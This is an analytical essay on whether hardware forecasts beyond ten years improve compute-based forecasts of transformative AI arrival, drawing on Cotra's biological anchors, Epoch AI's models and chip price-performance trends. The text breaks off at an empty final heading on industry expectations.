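# Do long-range hardware forecasts help predict when transformative AI will arrive?

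## What goes into a forecast of transformative AI based on computing power?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters predict its arrival by estimating when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train such a system. The result is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the arrival date. One input is a prediction of how cheap computer hardware will become, sometimes as far ahead as 2100.

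The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Comparing transformative AI to the industrial revolution is loose, so Cotra gave a more precise definition in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She said transformative AI would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 as it does now. That definition doesn't specify the technology, so for her model Cotra narrowed it to a single trained system, many copies of which would bring about the change, and asked when the computation to train it would become affordable. She granted that transformative AI could arrive sooner if a collection of specialised systems brought about the change first, or later if data or training environments were still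 missing when the computation became affordable.

Forecasters single out computation partly because it is easier to count than ideas or data. Its role in the history of deep learning is another reason. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its guide to Cotra's report, that many successful deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had far more computation to run them on.

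### The supply of effective compute

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over and over against data. The work consists of simple arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation is a FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a machine.)

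Price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. It equals the number of operations a chip performs before its owner replaces it, divided by the chip's price. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI assumes a price of $5,000 and arrives at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so each chip performs about 2 × 10²¹ operations in its working life. At that rate, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

Researchers also find ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. The yearly fall in the computation needed is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks for this directly by looking for later models that match an earlier one's capabilities with less training compute. Several recent estimates are near a factor of three a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's estimate that the requirement halves every eight months,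 a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). These figures are less comparable than they appear, because *The Price of Progress* starts from the cost of running models on benchmarks, not the cost of training them.

Effective compute combines all of this. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of a FLOP spent with 2025 software that does the work of ten FLOP with 2020 software. For the largest training run in a given year,

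effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain.

Since the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too, and the logarithms of those factors add. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Their product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute itself, although the hardware figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute grows almost sixteenfold a year. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), spending adds 0.54 a year, hardware 0.17 and algorithms 0.48, so hardware contributes about a seventh of the total of 1.19.

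The identity is exact, but its terms need not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years algorithms contributed more than four orders of magnitude and raw computation seven. In the paper's experiments, most of the innovations gave small gains that did not depend on scale and together came to less than tenfold. Much of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more in larger training runs, so some of the progress that the identity attributes to algorithms would not have appeared in small runs.

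### The requirement, and Cotra's anchors

A forecast compares this supply with a compute requirement, which is the effective compute at which transformative AI becomes possible. Nobody knows how large this requirement is. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. If one can estimate the computation in the process that produced human brains, it may indicate how much a machine would need.

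Her main estimates start from the speed of the brain. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, fires about once a second, and Cotra's central assumption is that each firing does the work of one to ten FLOP. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs tend to fall short of evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes when talking to Filan), so she gave the transformative model ten times the brain's figure. She then worked out how many parameters a neural network of that size would have, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and how much training they would need:

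training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of data points needed to train them, with K and α estimated from earlier networks. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds that pass before the model gets feedback that counts as one data point. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, one that plays StarCraft may wait ten minutes to learn whether it won, and feedback through natural selection takes years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to several years, which moves the median requirement from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She split this range into three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons.

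Her other anchors skip some of these steps. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra's adjustments for the inefficiency of machines raise to about 10²⁸. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. *Biological Anchors*, a lay account of the report, reconstructs this total by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor uses the brain's speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

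### From two curves to a date

With constant growth, the date at which supply meets a given requirement follows from one line of arithmetic:

crossing year = starting year + log₁₀(requirement ÷ starting effective compute) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

Cotra, for example, assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that, that price-performance would double every two and a half years, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, the combined growth is 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.39 orders of magnitude per year. With a starting point of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, each extra factor of ten in the compute requirement delays the forecast date by about 2.6 years. The medians below come from Epoch AI's guide, and the dates come from the formula.

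| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median requirement (FLOP) | Crossing year at constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 2039 |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's parameter count | 10³³ | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2045 |
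| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 2052 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2062 |

Cotra's own curves flatten over time because she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, capped algorithmic gains at one to five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor, and let price-performance level off. They therefore cross the high anchors later than in the table. She also treated algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute required, while Davidson treats it as a rise in effective compute, but this choice doesn't change the crossing date.

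Because the computing requirement is uncertain, the forecast is a distribution over dates. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that the requirement lies below that year's supply. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural network anchors together, 10% each on the genome and evolution anchors, 5% on the lifetime anchor, and the remaining 10% on the possibility that all of them are too low. She gave less weight to requirements small enough that somebody could already have met them, reasoning that if a million dollars were enough, somebody would have done it. The resulting distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Growing at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, supply would take 56 years to cross that range, so the forecast dates would vary widely even without any disagreement about hardware. The forecast gave about an 8% chance before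 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as no longer plausible.

Epoch AI's 2023 model used the same method but based the requirement on a scaling law, an equation that relates a language model's errors to its size and training data. Epoch estimated how much computation a language model would need for its scientific writing to be hard to tell from a human expert's. The program draws random values for the requirement, spending, hardware and algorithms many times, and calculates the share of runs in which the available computation has passed the requirement by each year. The median was 2029, 23 years before Cotra's, but a tenth of the distribution lay after 2084.

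### Where hardware comes in

Hardware enters these models as FLOP per dollar, the middle term of the identity. Cotra told Filan that computing had improved by about twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years and that progress seemed to be slowing, so she guessed that the next 80 years would bring half as much, six orders of magnitude. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down her more detailed argument for the nearer term. Over some twenty years, more efficient transistors could bring a factor of three and chips designed for deep learning a factor of six. Spreading research costs over longer product cycles, lower sale prices as chips go out of date more slowly, and economies of scale would each contribute a further factor of two. Together these give a 144-fold gain, or one doubling every 2.8 years. Some of the savings depend on slower technical progress, which keeps designs current for longer.

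The supply-side inputs received less care than the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent relatively little time on any of the three. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she acknowledged that the hardware forecast was probably the least informed piece of the model, though she told Filan it was algorithmic progress. She also told Filan that the results depend more on the rates of progress than on where progress stops, because her ceilings applied only after about 2060. When *Biological Anchors* tried a slower hardware trend, with prices halving every 3.5 years, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But that test also changed the anchor weights, the spending cap, economic growth and the algorithmic rate, so it cannot isolate the effect of hardware.

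Forecasters can project hardware progress in different ways. Trend extrapolation fits a growth rate to past chips and extends it. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which doesn't directly describe speed or price. An industry roadmap sets out which generations of technology chipmakers and their suppliers expect to manufacture, by when, and which problems they must solve first. A physical-limit estimate uses the laws of physics, for example the least energy an operation can use, to put a ceiling on computation, but doesn't predict when hardware will reach it. Cotra's curve is an extrapolation with a guessed ceiling. Epoch AI's model extends a projection for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI training runs, and adds up to a 250-fold gain from specialised designs.

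A long-range hardware forecast, one that looks more than about ten years ahead, would replace guesses about future price-performance with firmer estimates. It would not reduce uncertainty about how much computing power transformative AI requires, and spending and algorithms would still affect how much effective computing power is available. Would knowing price-performance in 2040 or 2050 change the probability distribution of arrival dates?

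## Why might hardware forecasts beyond ten years tell us nothing about the date?

Better long-range hardware forecasts might change almost nothing about the predicted date of transformative AI. This view comes from a short exchange in 2021 beneath an online essay on the future of Moore's law, whose author expected chips to keep improving for longer than many people in the industry did. Lennart Heim, who wrote *Compute governance and conclusions* (2021), part three of the series *Transformative AI and Compute*, asked the essayist for hardware forecasts that could inform AI timelines. Heim wrote that Cotra had acknowledged that someone who knew the field better could easily improve on her figure for price-performance. The essayist knew the field but doubted that a better figure would help.

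### Four premises and a concession

The reasoning in the reply comes down to four premises:

1. The essayist could not attach firm dates to hardware progress after about 2030.
2. Before 2030, the range of sums that somebody might spend on the problem is wider than the improvement to expect from hardware.
3. If current architectures, scaled up to roughly the level of the human brain, provide most of what transformative AI requires, nobody needs to worry about hardware in the longer term.
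4. If they do not, nobody knows how much computation to wait for, so there is nothing to compare a prediction of later hardware with.

Together, the last two premises imply that either current architectures are enough and transformative AI arrives before the long-range part of the forecast begins, or they are not and nobody can turn the forecast into a date. The spending premise covers the years before 2030, when hardware predictions are still fairly firm. The essayist thought that even someone who knew exactly how much compute today's techniques require would gain little from better hardware predictions for those years.

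A large error in forecasting hardware or spending may move the predicted date by less than two years. Suppose we know how much compute transformative AI requires, and effective compute grows by 1.19 orders of magnitude a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's recent figures. If hardware turns out three times worse than expected, effective compute reaches the requirement about five months later than forecast. If the largest training run costs $1 billion instead of the expected $100 billion, the delay is 20 months.

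The essayist conceded that long-term hardware progress is relevant. Scaling up AI systems has kept giving them useful cognitive abilities, and a long hardware roadmap implies that developers will continue scaling until it stops working or they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. But the essayist did not know how to estimate when either would happen, and would say only that AGI is technically plausible and could come moderately soon if things go fast.

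This is a large concession, because information can change a timeline without pointing to a particular year. A forecaster might see a 30% chance that chips will stop improving around 2030, expect no transformative AI this century if they do, and give it a 70% chance by 2100 if they don't. The overall chance by 2100 is then 49%. A convincing roadmap could lower the chance of a halt to 10% without dating anything. The overall chance would then rise to 63%, and the median date would move from just after 2100 to some time before it.

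### How to measure what a forecast is worth

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measures how informative a question is by how much a forecaster should expect to change their mind on learning the answer. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but will almost certainly not happen therefore gets a low score. Eight people with strong forecasting records estimated how likely various events were and how each would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The best question in the main comparison, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, reached only 6.34% of the maximum possible score, and a question about deep learning revenue reached 1.68%. On subjects this uncertain, a forecast can be among the most informative available and still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

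The same approach gives a rough measure for long-range hardware forecasts:

usefulness ≈ probability that transformative AI has not arrived within ten years × average change in the forecast date if it has not.

The usefulness of a long-range hardware forecast is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived in ten years, multiplied by the average number of years the forecast would then move the predicted date, whether earlier or later. The first factor matters because chips that go on sale in 2040 cannot affect an arrival in 2032. The second ignores direction because a consistent forecaster cannot expect a new forecast to move the date later on average. Anyone who expected that would already have moved the date. The size of the change also depends on how reliable the forecast is, so a roadmap for 2045 that is barely better than the guess it replaces will barely move the date. If there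 is a 40% chance that transformative AI has not arrived in ten years, and a hardware forecast would then move the date by five years on average, its usefulness is two years.

In these terms, the essayist's dilemma is the claim that one of the two factors is always close to zero. If current architectures suffice, the question will be settled within ten years. If they don't, it will still be open, but the hardware forecast will not change the estimated date.

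The first factor varies a lot between models. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a 92% chance that transformative AI would still be unaffordable in 2030, so for anyone who accepted it, only the second factor could justify ignoring long-range hardware forecasts. Epoch AI's 2023 model had a median of 2029, which implies a less than even chance that transformative AI was more than ten years away.

### How spending compares with hardware

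The spending premise compares a range of possible spending with an amount of hardware progress, but strictly it should compare that range with the uncertainty about hardware progress. If everybody knew that chips would become 20 times better by 2028, a forecast of that gain would add no information. This correction helps the essayist's case, because the uncertainty about hardware progress over a few years is usually smaller than the progress itself. The essay anticipated roughly a 20-fold rise (1.3 orders of magnitude) in the density of transistors on graphics processors by about 2028. It also treated $10 billion as a modest guess at what somebody might invest in training a model, when the most expensive run in any published paper had cost about $1 million, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. That is a range of four orders of magnitude.

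The growth of training compute in the 2010s also supports the premise, with some complications. *On AI and Compute* discusses an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power used in the largest projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, in the loose sense of growth in generally available computation, doubling had taken 18 months to two years. Compute for the largest projects therefore grew by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 under Moore's law, so ordinary hardware progress would account for less than a fifth of the growth.

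Higher spending explains only part of the remaining growth. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that researchers had also moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, so performance rose much faster than the number of transistors. The 3.5-month doubling time was also probably too short. A later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, which means ordinary hardware progress accounts for between a quarter and a third of the growth.

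The amount of disagreement among informed people about each input is more direct evidence. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The table uses the tournament's 2024 figures as starting values for 2025 and extends both sets of growth rates without a ceiling. The gaps are in orders of magnitude.

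| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Gap in 2030 | Gap in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion, doubling every 2.5 years | $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸, doubling every 2.5 years | 7 × 10¹⁷, doubling every 4.1 years | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The disagreement about spending is nearly twice as wide as the disagreement about hardware in both 2030 and 2050, as the essayist would expect. But the hardware gap in 2050 is 1.9 orders of magnitude, as wide as the spending gap in 2030. If a gap of that size is enough to make spending the main uncertainty of this decade, it can't be negligible later. The premise about spending covers only the years before 2030, so it doesn't imply that long-range hardware uncertainty is small.

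The disagreements over spending and hardware also have different causes. On spending, Cotra started from how much companies would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards, while many superforecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. On hardware, part of the initial gap exists because Cotra used the discounted prices that large companies pay, while the tournament asked about retail prices. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run gap to different views on whether new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light to calculate, will make computation much cheaper. A long-range hardware forecast could help with that question but could do little to resolve the disagreement over spending.

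When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model and left her requirement distribution unchanged, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The probability that enough computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Spending made the most difference, and hardware prices were the other main contributor. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, although the tournament had asked only about image classification up to 2030. The 40-year shift comes from all three inputs together, so it can't be attributed to hardware alone, but it does suggest that something on the supply side matters.

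Hadshar also gives two reasons for caution. First, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines if the compute requirement is low enough. (Changing only this requirement in Cotra's model can give a median of about 2030.) Second, the superforecasters did not believe the model's output. Their inputs give about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. The direct question was about world economic growth above 15% in a single year, which isn't quite what Cotra modelled. But a difference that large suggests that they doubted much more than her hardware curve, and a better curve would not have resolved those other doubts.

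### The case the dilemma leaves out

The dilemma omits the possibility that current architectures could produce transformative AI but need far more computation than anybody can buy by 2030. There would then be a computation requirement, contrary to the fourth premise, and hardware from after 2030 would help determine when supply reaches it, contrary to the third. The question would stay open for more than ten years and a hardware forecast could change the estimated date, so neither factor in the measure of usefulness would be close to zero.

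The essayist's third premise obscures this case because scaling architectures up to roughly brain parity could refer to the size of a network or to the computation needed to train it. These are very different in Cotra's model, where the median training requirements of her three anchors for a brain-sized network differ by up to five orders of magnitude. At the growth rates she assumed, before any ceilings, closing that gap takes about 13 years. So even if the essayist is right that a brain-sized network of the current kind would be enough, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could afford to train it in the 2030s or only in the 2050s.

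*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* treats the sufficiency of computation as a matter of degree. It considers what people could build with the algorithms and ideas of 2020 and a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more computation, and how likely it is that transformative AI would result. Someone may think that twelve orders of magnitude would probably be enough but that six, about the most anyone could expect in the short term, would probably not be. For that person, the date could depend on hardware growth beyond the short term. A higher total probability can still bring the forecast date closer. If the chance that twelve orders of magnitude are enough rises from about 50%, as in Cotra's distribution, to 80%, and is spread over the twelve in the same proportions, the median comes out in the late 2030s.

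The essayist's dilemma works only for someone who thinks the missing case is unlikely, and the essayist gave no reason to think so. Cotra's 2020 forecast put 70% of its probability between 2030 and 2100. All of those outcomes belong to the missing case, because each has a definite requirement that supply reaches only after 2030. Epoch AI's 2023 model has a much earlier median, but it still put about 40% of its probability between 2029 and 2084. Both figures depend on guesses about the requirement, so neither is a measurement.

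Hardware assumptions matter most if the computation required for transformative AI is at the high end of estimates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that her model reaches so much computation by 2100 mainly because she assumed rapid progress in price-performance. Its author thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He also objected that she used a single guess for each supply input, which left uncertainty about those inputs out of her final distribution. Including it would widen the range of dates. One reader replied that it should also raise the probability of arrival before 2030, because progress could be faster than she guessed.

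The more recent *Slowdown After 2028* warns that if the computation available around 2030 isn't enough for transformative AI, the wait could last decades, because training compute will by then be growing three to four times more slowly.

### Which premises can evidence settle?

The essayist presented the premise about predicting when hardware will arrive as a statement about personal predictions, but the argument works only if the premise is true of everyone's. People can test that by comparing old hardware predictions with what manufacturers later produced.

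Records of training costs and chip prices can test the spending premise only while spending is free to rise. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 2018 estimate by Ryan Carey that, if a project could cost no more than about 1% of US GDP, the growth in spending would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts the end around 2030, when the largest training runs would cost about a trillion dollars. After that, spending might grow at close to the wider economy's 2% a year. Under such a ceiling, the range of possible spending would widen much more slowly, while uncertainty about hardware would keep growing.

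The third premise is true almost by definition if "enough" means enough at a scale that somebody can afford by 2030. We don't yet know whether current architectures are enough in that sense, but this decade's training runs will provide much of the evidence. If the systems fall short, that alone won't show whether they needed more computation or a different design. Forecasters would still have a compute requirement if more computation was needed, though a higher one than they had hoped, but they might have none if the Systems needed a different design.

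The fourth premise describes what is currently known, so finding a credible requirement for a different kind of system would overturn it. It also depends on the first premise. The essayist remarked that firm dates for physical technology would at least let a forecaster say in which decade developers would try each type of architecture. That would be useful even without a known requirement, and the essayist set it aside only because such dates were lacking. If somebody can date hardware progress well beyond 2030, the first premise is false and the fourth no longer makes the forecast useless by itself.

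## How far ahead can computer hardware be predicted?

The essayist could not attach firm dates to hardware progress after about 2030. Whether others can depends partly on which property of a chip they try to predict. The number of transistors per square millimetre has followed a fairly smooth curve for half a century. Processor speed and memory also followed smooth curves, but departed from them within a few years. Forecasting transformative AI requires predicting price-performance, which depends on all three and is harder to measure than any of them.

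### Trends that lasted and trends that broke

Transistors are tiny electrical switches, and a modern processor contains billions of them. The essay plotted their density in the most advanced chips over 50 years and found that it doubled every 2.5 years. Density stayed close to the trend line even though chipmakers redesigned the transistor during that period and the machines that print the finest circuits arrived many years late. Around 2000, people in the industry were already joking about predictions that the trend was about to end, and density has risen about 300-fold since then.

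The essay took this as evidence that Moore's law had not slowed down, but its totals suggest that it had. A 300-fold rise in 20 years is a doubling every 2.4 years. The total over 50 years was more than 30 million-fold, so density must have doubled about every 1.8 years in the first three decades. Someone who extended that older rate from 2000 to 2020 would have expected a 2,000-fold rise, about seven times too much. The totals are rounded, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that a small change in doubling time can make a 20-year forecast wrong by several times.

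Improvements in speed ended much more suddenly. For decades, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so each generation of chips performed better without using more power. This trend, called Dennard scaling, began to falter around 2005, according to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*. Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff* that clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, have been flat since 2004. This could not have been predicted from the trend in transistor density, which kept rising. Chipmakers used the extra transistors for more cores, which work in parallel. That suits neural networks but helps much less with programs whose steps must run in order.

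DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, stopped following its earlier trend around 2010, when prices and capacities stagnated. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge must be large enough to read reliably, and its size depends on the capacitor's surface area, so manufacturers had to make capacitors taller to make them narrower. The essayist did not expect the old trend to return.

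But the DRAM stall limited AI hardware less than it might have. Constantin found that DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can exchange data with memory, had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while processing speed had grown 90,000-fold. Extending the bandwidth trend, she calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 unless developers let training runs spend more than twice as long moving data. Chipmakers have since raised bandwidth much faster by stacking layers of DRAM and giving them more connections to the processor. Wccftech reported that Rubin, NVIDIA's newest accelerator (a chip designed for AI), has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell. NVIDIA's current specification implies a factor of 2.4. Either way, one generation brought most of the improvement expected from the old trend for the rest of the decade. Constantin had considered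 stacked memory, but she thought its price and the heat it produces would limit its use.

### How fast does computation get cheaper?

Researchers disagree even about past trends in price-performance. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that performance per dollar for the cheapest graphics processors (GPUs) was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Computers in general had improved tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, and about every eight years over 75 years.

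The data were poor. Some sources reported FLOP per second without explaining how they measured it, and many chips had no clear release price. The AI Impacts researchers say they repeatedly got unbelievable results and then looked for the mistake. They warn that this method misses mistakes that produce believable results.

In 2022, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 models in the sample that machine learning researchers had used, it doubled every 2.07 years. These rates are faster than AI Impacts's estimate, which the choice of chips helps explain, since the two groups were largely measuring different ones. AI Impacts wanted the cheapest computation available. When Epoch AI took only the GPU with the best performance per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years. That is a tenfold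 gain in 9.8 years, almost within the range AI Impacts had given. Epoch AI suspected that the faster trend for machine learning chips partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs, and it recommended using the figure of about 2.5 years.

Epoch AI has since measured the chips that customers actually bought from 2023 to 2025, weighting each by the amount spent on it. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year. The measure multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles, so using shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The same measurement made in mid-2024 would have shown very little growth.

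The last column extends each rate for 25 years. None of the researchers made these extrapolations.

| Measurement | Doubling time (years) | Gain over 25 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, computers over the previous 25 years | 1.2 | 1,800,000-fold |
| AI Impacts, computers over 75 years | 2.4 | 1,300-fold |
| AI Impacts, cheapest GPUs up to 2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 37- to 320-fold |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 | 1,100-fold |
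| Epoch AI, machine learning GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.07 | 4,300-fold |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 | 21,000-fold |

Choosing a different historical measurement can therefore change a 25-year forecast by several orders of magnitude. Even the newest measurement has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to anything from 2,200-fold to more than 300,000-fold over 25 years.

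Prices also include profit, which can't be predicted from engineering trends. Most of the spending went to NVIDIA, whose margins are high. The average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. Google's TPU v6e delivered 3.6 × 10¹² per dollar, but Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Tougher competition could considerably lower what NVIDIA's customers pay for computation, even without technical progress.

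### Where would graphics processors stop improving?

A forecaster can model what makes chips faster and estimate when those improvements will run out, instead of extending a price trend. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* does this with data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. One part of its model relates a GPU's performance to its features, and another projects those features forward until they reach a limit.

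The researchers started with 21 candidate features and kept the six that correlated with performance, improved steadily over time and had a plausible causal effect. A model using only two of these, transistor size and the number of cores, scored best on a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. Core count alone explained 94% of the variation in the logarithm of performance, and transistor size alone explained about half. Their contributions overlap because smaller transistors leave room for more cores.

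Transistor size and the number of cores both have limits. The researchers assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the scale of a silicon atom, and that the limit probably lies between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Once shrinking ends, designers can still divide the same number of transistors into more and simpler cores. But each core needs a minimum number of transistors, and the lowest number in the data was about 600,000. The researchers drew values for both limits 1,000 times and ran each projection until it reached them. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Performance then stays flat because the model contains no other source of progress. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

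Epoch AI converts this plateau to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. That is about the number of operations one such GPU would perform in three years, so Epoch AI seems not to have divided by the GPU's price. At $5,000 per GPU, the price in Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, the plateau would be 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, which is 5 to 50 times that model's 4 × 10¹⁷.

The forecast refers to calculations in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits. Rubin performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FP32 operations per second, so it is already within the range of the predicted plateau in 2026. Rubin consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as manufacturers can print, so part of its performance comes from using more silicon. The forecast is consistent with events so far, but nobody can tell before the 2030s whether progress in FP32 will stop.

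However, AI developers now train models mostly with shorter numbers, which are less precise but need less circuitry and memory. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications for one Rubin accelerator.

| Number format | Bits | Operations per second | Compared with the top of the predicted FP32 plateau | Bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| BF16 | 16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ |
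| FP8 | 8 | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 17.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 35 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Using 4-bit numbers, Rubin performs 35 times as many operations per second as the highest value Epoch AI predicted for the plateau. Shorter numbers explain only part of this gap. Measured in bit-operations, the chip still does 15 times as much work in BF16 as in FP32, because BF16 calculations run on tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI had said that its model excluded tensor cores. Its FP32 forecast may still be right, but anyone who used it to predict training compute would have been wrong by one or two orders of magnitude within four years.

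Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also treats these gains as an addition to the basic trend. Performance has grown by 36% a year with 16-bit numbers and at a similar rate with 32-bit numbers, while shorter formats and tensor cores have brought further improvements. Those improvements can't continue in the same way for long, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

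### How are the predictions for 2028 doing?

The essayist's own technical forecast, taken from an industry roadmap, was that transistor density would reach about a billion per square millimetre around 2028, up from about 50 million in the GPUs of 2021. The comparison with spending uses this 20-fold rise.

Rubin allows a rough check two years early. It has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). If each of its two dies is 814 square millimetres, like NVIDIA's earlier H100, the density is about 200 million transistors per square millimetre. On that assumption, GPUs have become about four times denser in five years and would have to become another five times denser in two years to reach a billion per square millimetre.

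That looks very unlikely. The old trend did much better than the roadmap, because a doubling every 2.5 years from 50 million in 2021 gives exactly 200 million in 2026 and about 350 million in 2028. The essayist had warned that earlier predictions had been wrong and that progress might not follow the roadmap.

A commenter on the essay thought transistor density was the wrong thing to watch, because power use limits chip designers more than the number of transistors does. They gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would perform about ten times more operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about a hundred times more. The tenfold gain would combine a factor of two from better manufacturing with a factor of five from better circuits for multiplying low-precision numbers. The essayist was more pessimistic, at least leaving aside changes in chip architecture.

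The result so far depends on the number format used for the operations. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip in 2021, performed 3.12 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. At 250 watts, the commenter's figure for the chip, that is 1.2 × 10¹² operations per joule. NVIDIA now specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which works out at 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, 7 × 10¹² at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. Efficiency has therefore improved by about 30% for 16-bit operations, or 11-fold if Rubin's 4-bit operations are compared with the A100's 16-bit ones. These comparisons understate the gain, because the data centre's power also runs other equipment.

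The commenter expected most of the improvement to come from low-precision arithmetic, so it seems fair to count the shorter formats and call the prediction a success. The prediction was also close to the trend reported in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which would produce a tenfold improvement in seven years.

### What does the chip industry expect?

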